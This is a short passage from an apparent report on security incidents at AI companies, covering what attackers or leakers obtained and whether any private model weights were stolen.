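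Later reports give much less detail about what attackers took. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes an April 2025 study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which had learned of an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre. The attackers stole intellectual property, but TIME does not say whether this included weights. Anthropic mentions the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face's servers, which involved OpenAI models under test, but does not report any theft of private weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained an API key that let them use an unreleased model for about two weeks, but ai.rud.is reports that they did not reach its weights.

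Ynet points out that the December article on OpenAI and Anthropic gives no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. The NovelAI, Llama and Mistral leaks became public because someone posted the files, which a spy would have kept secret.
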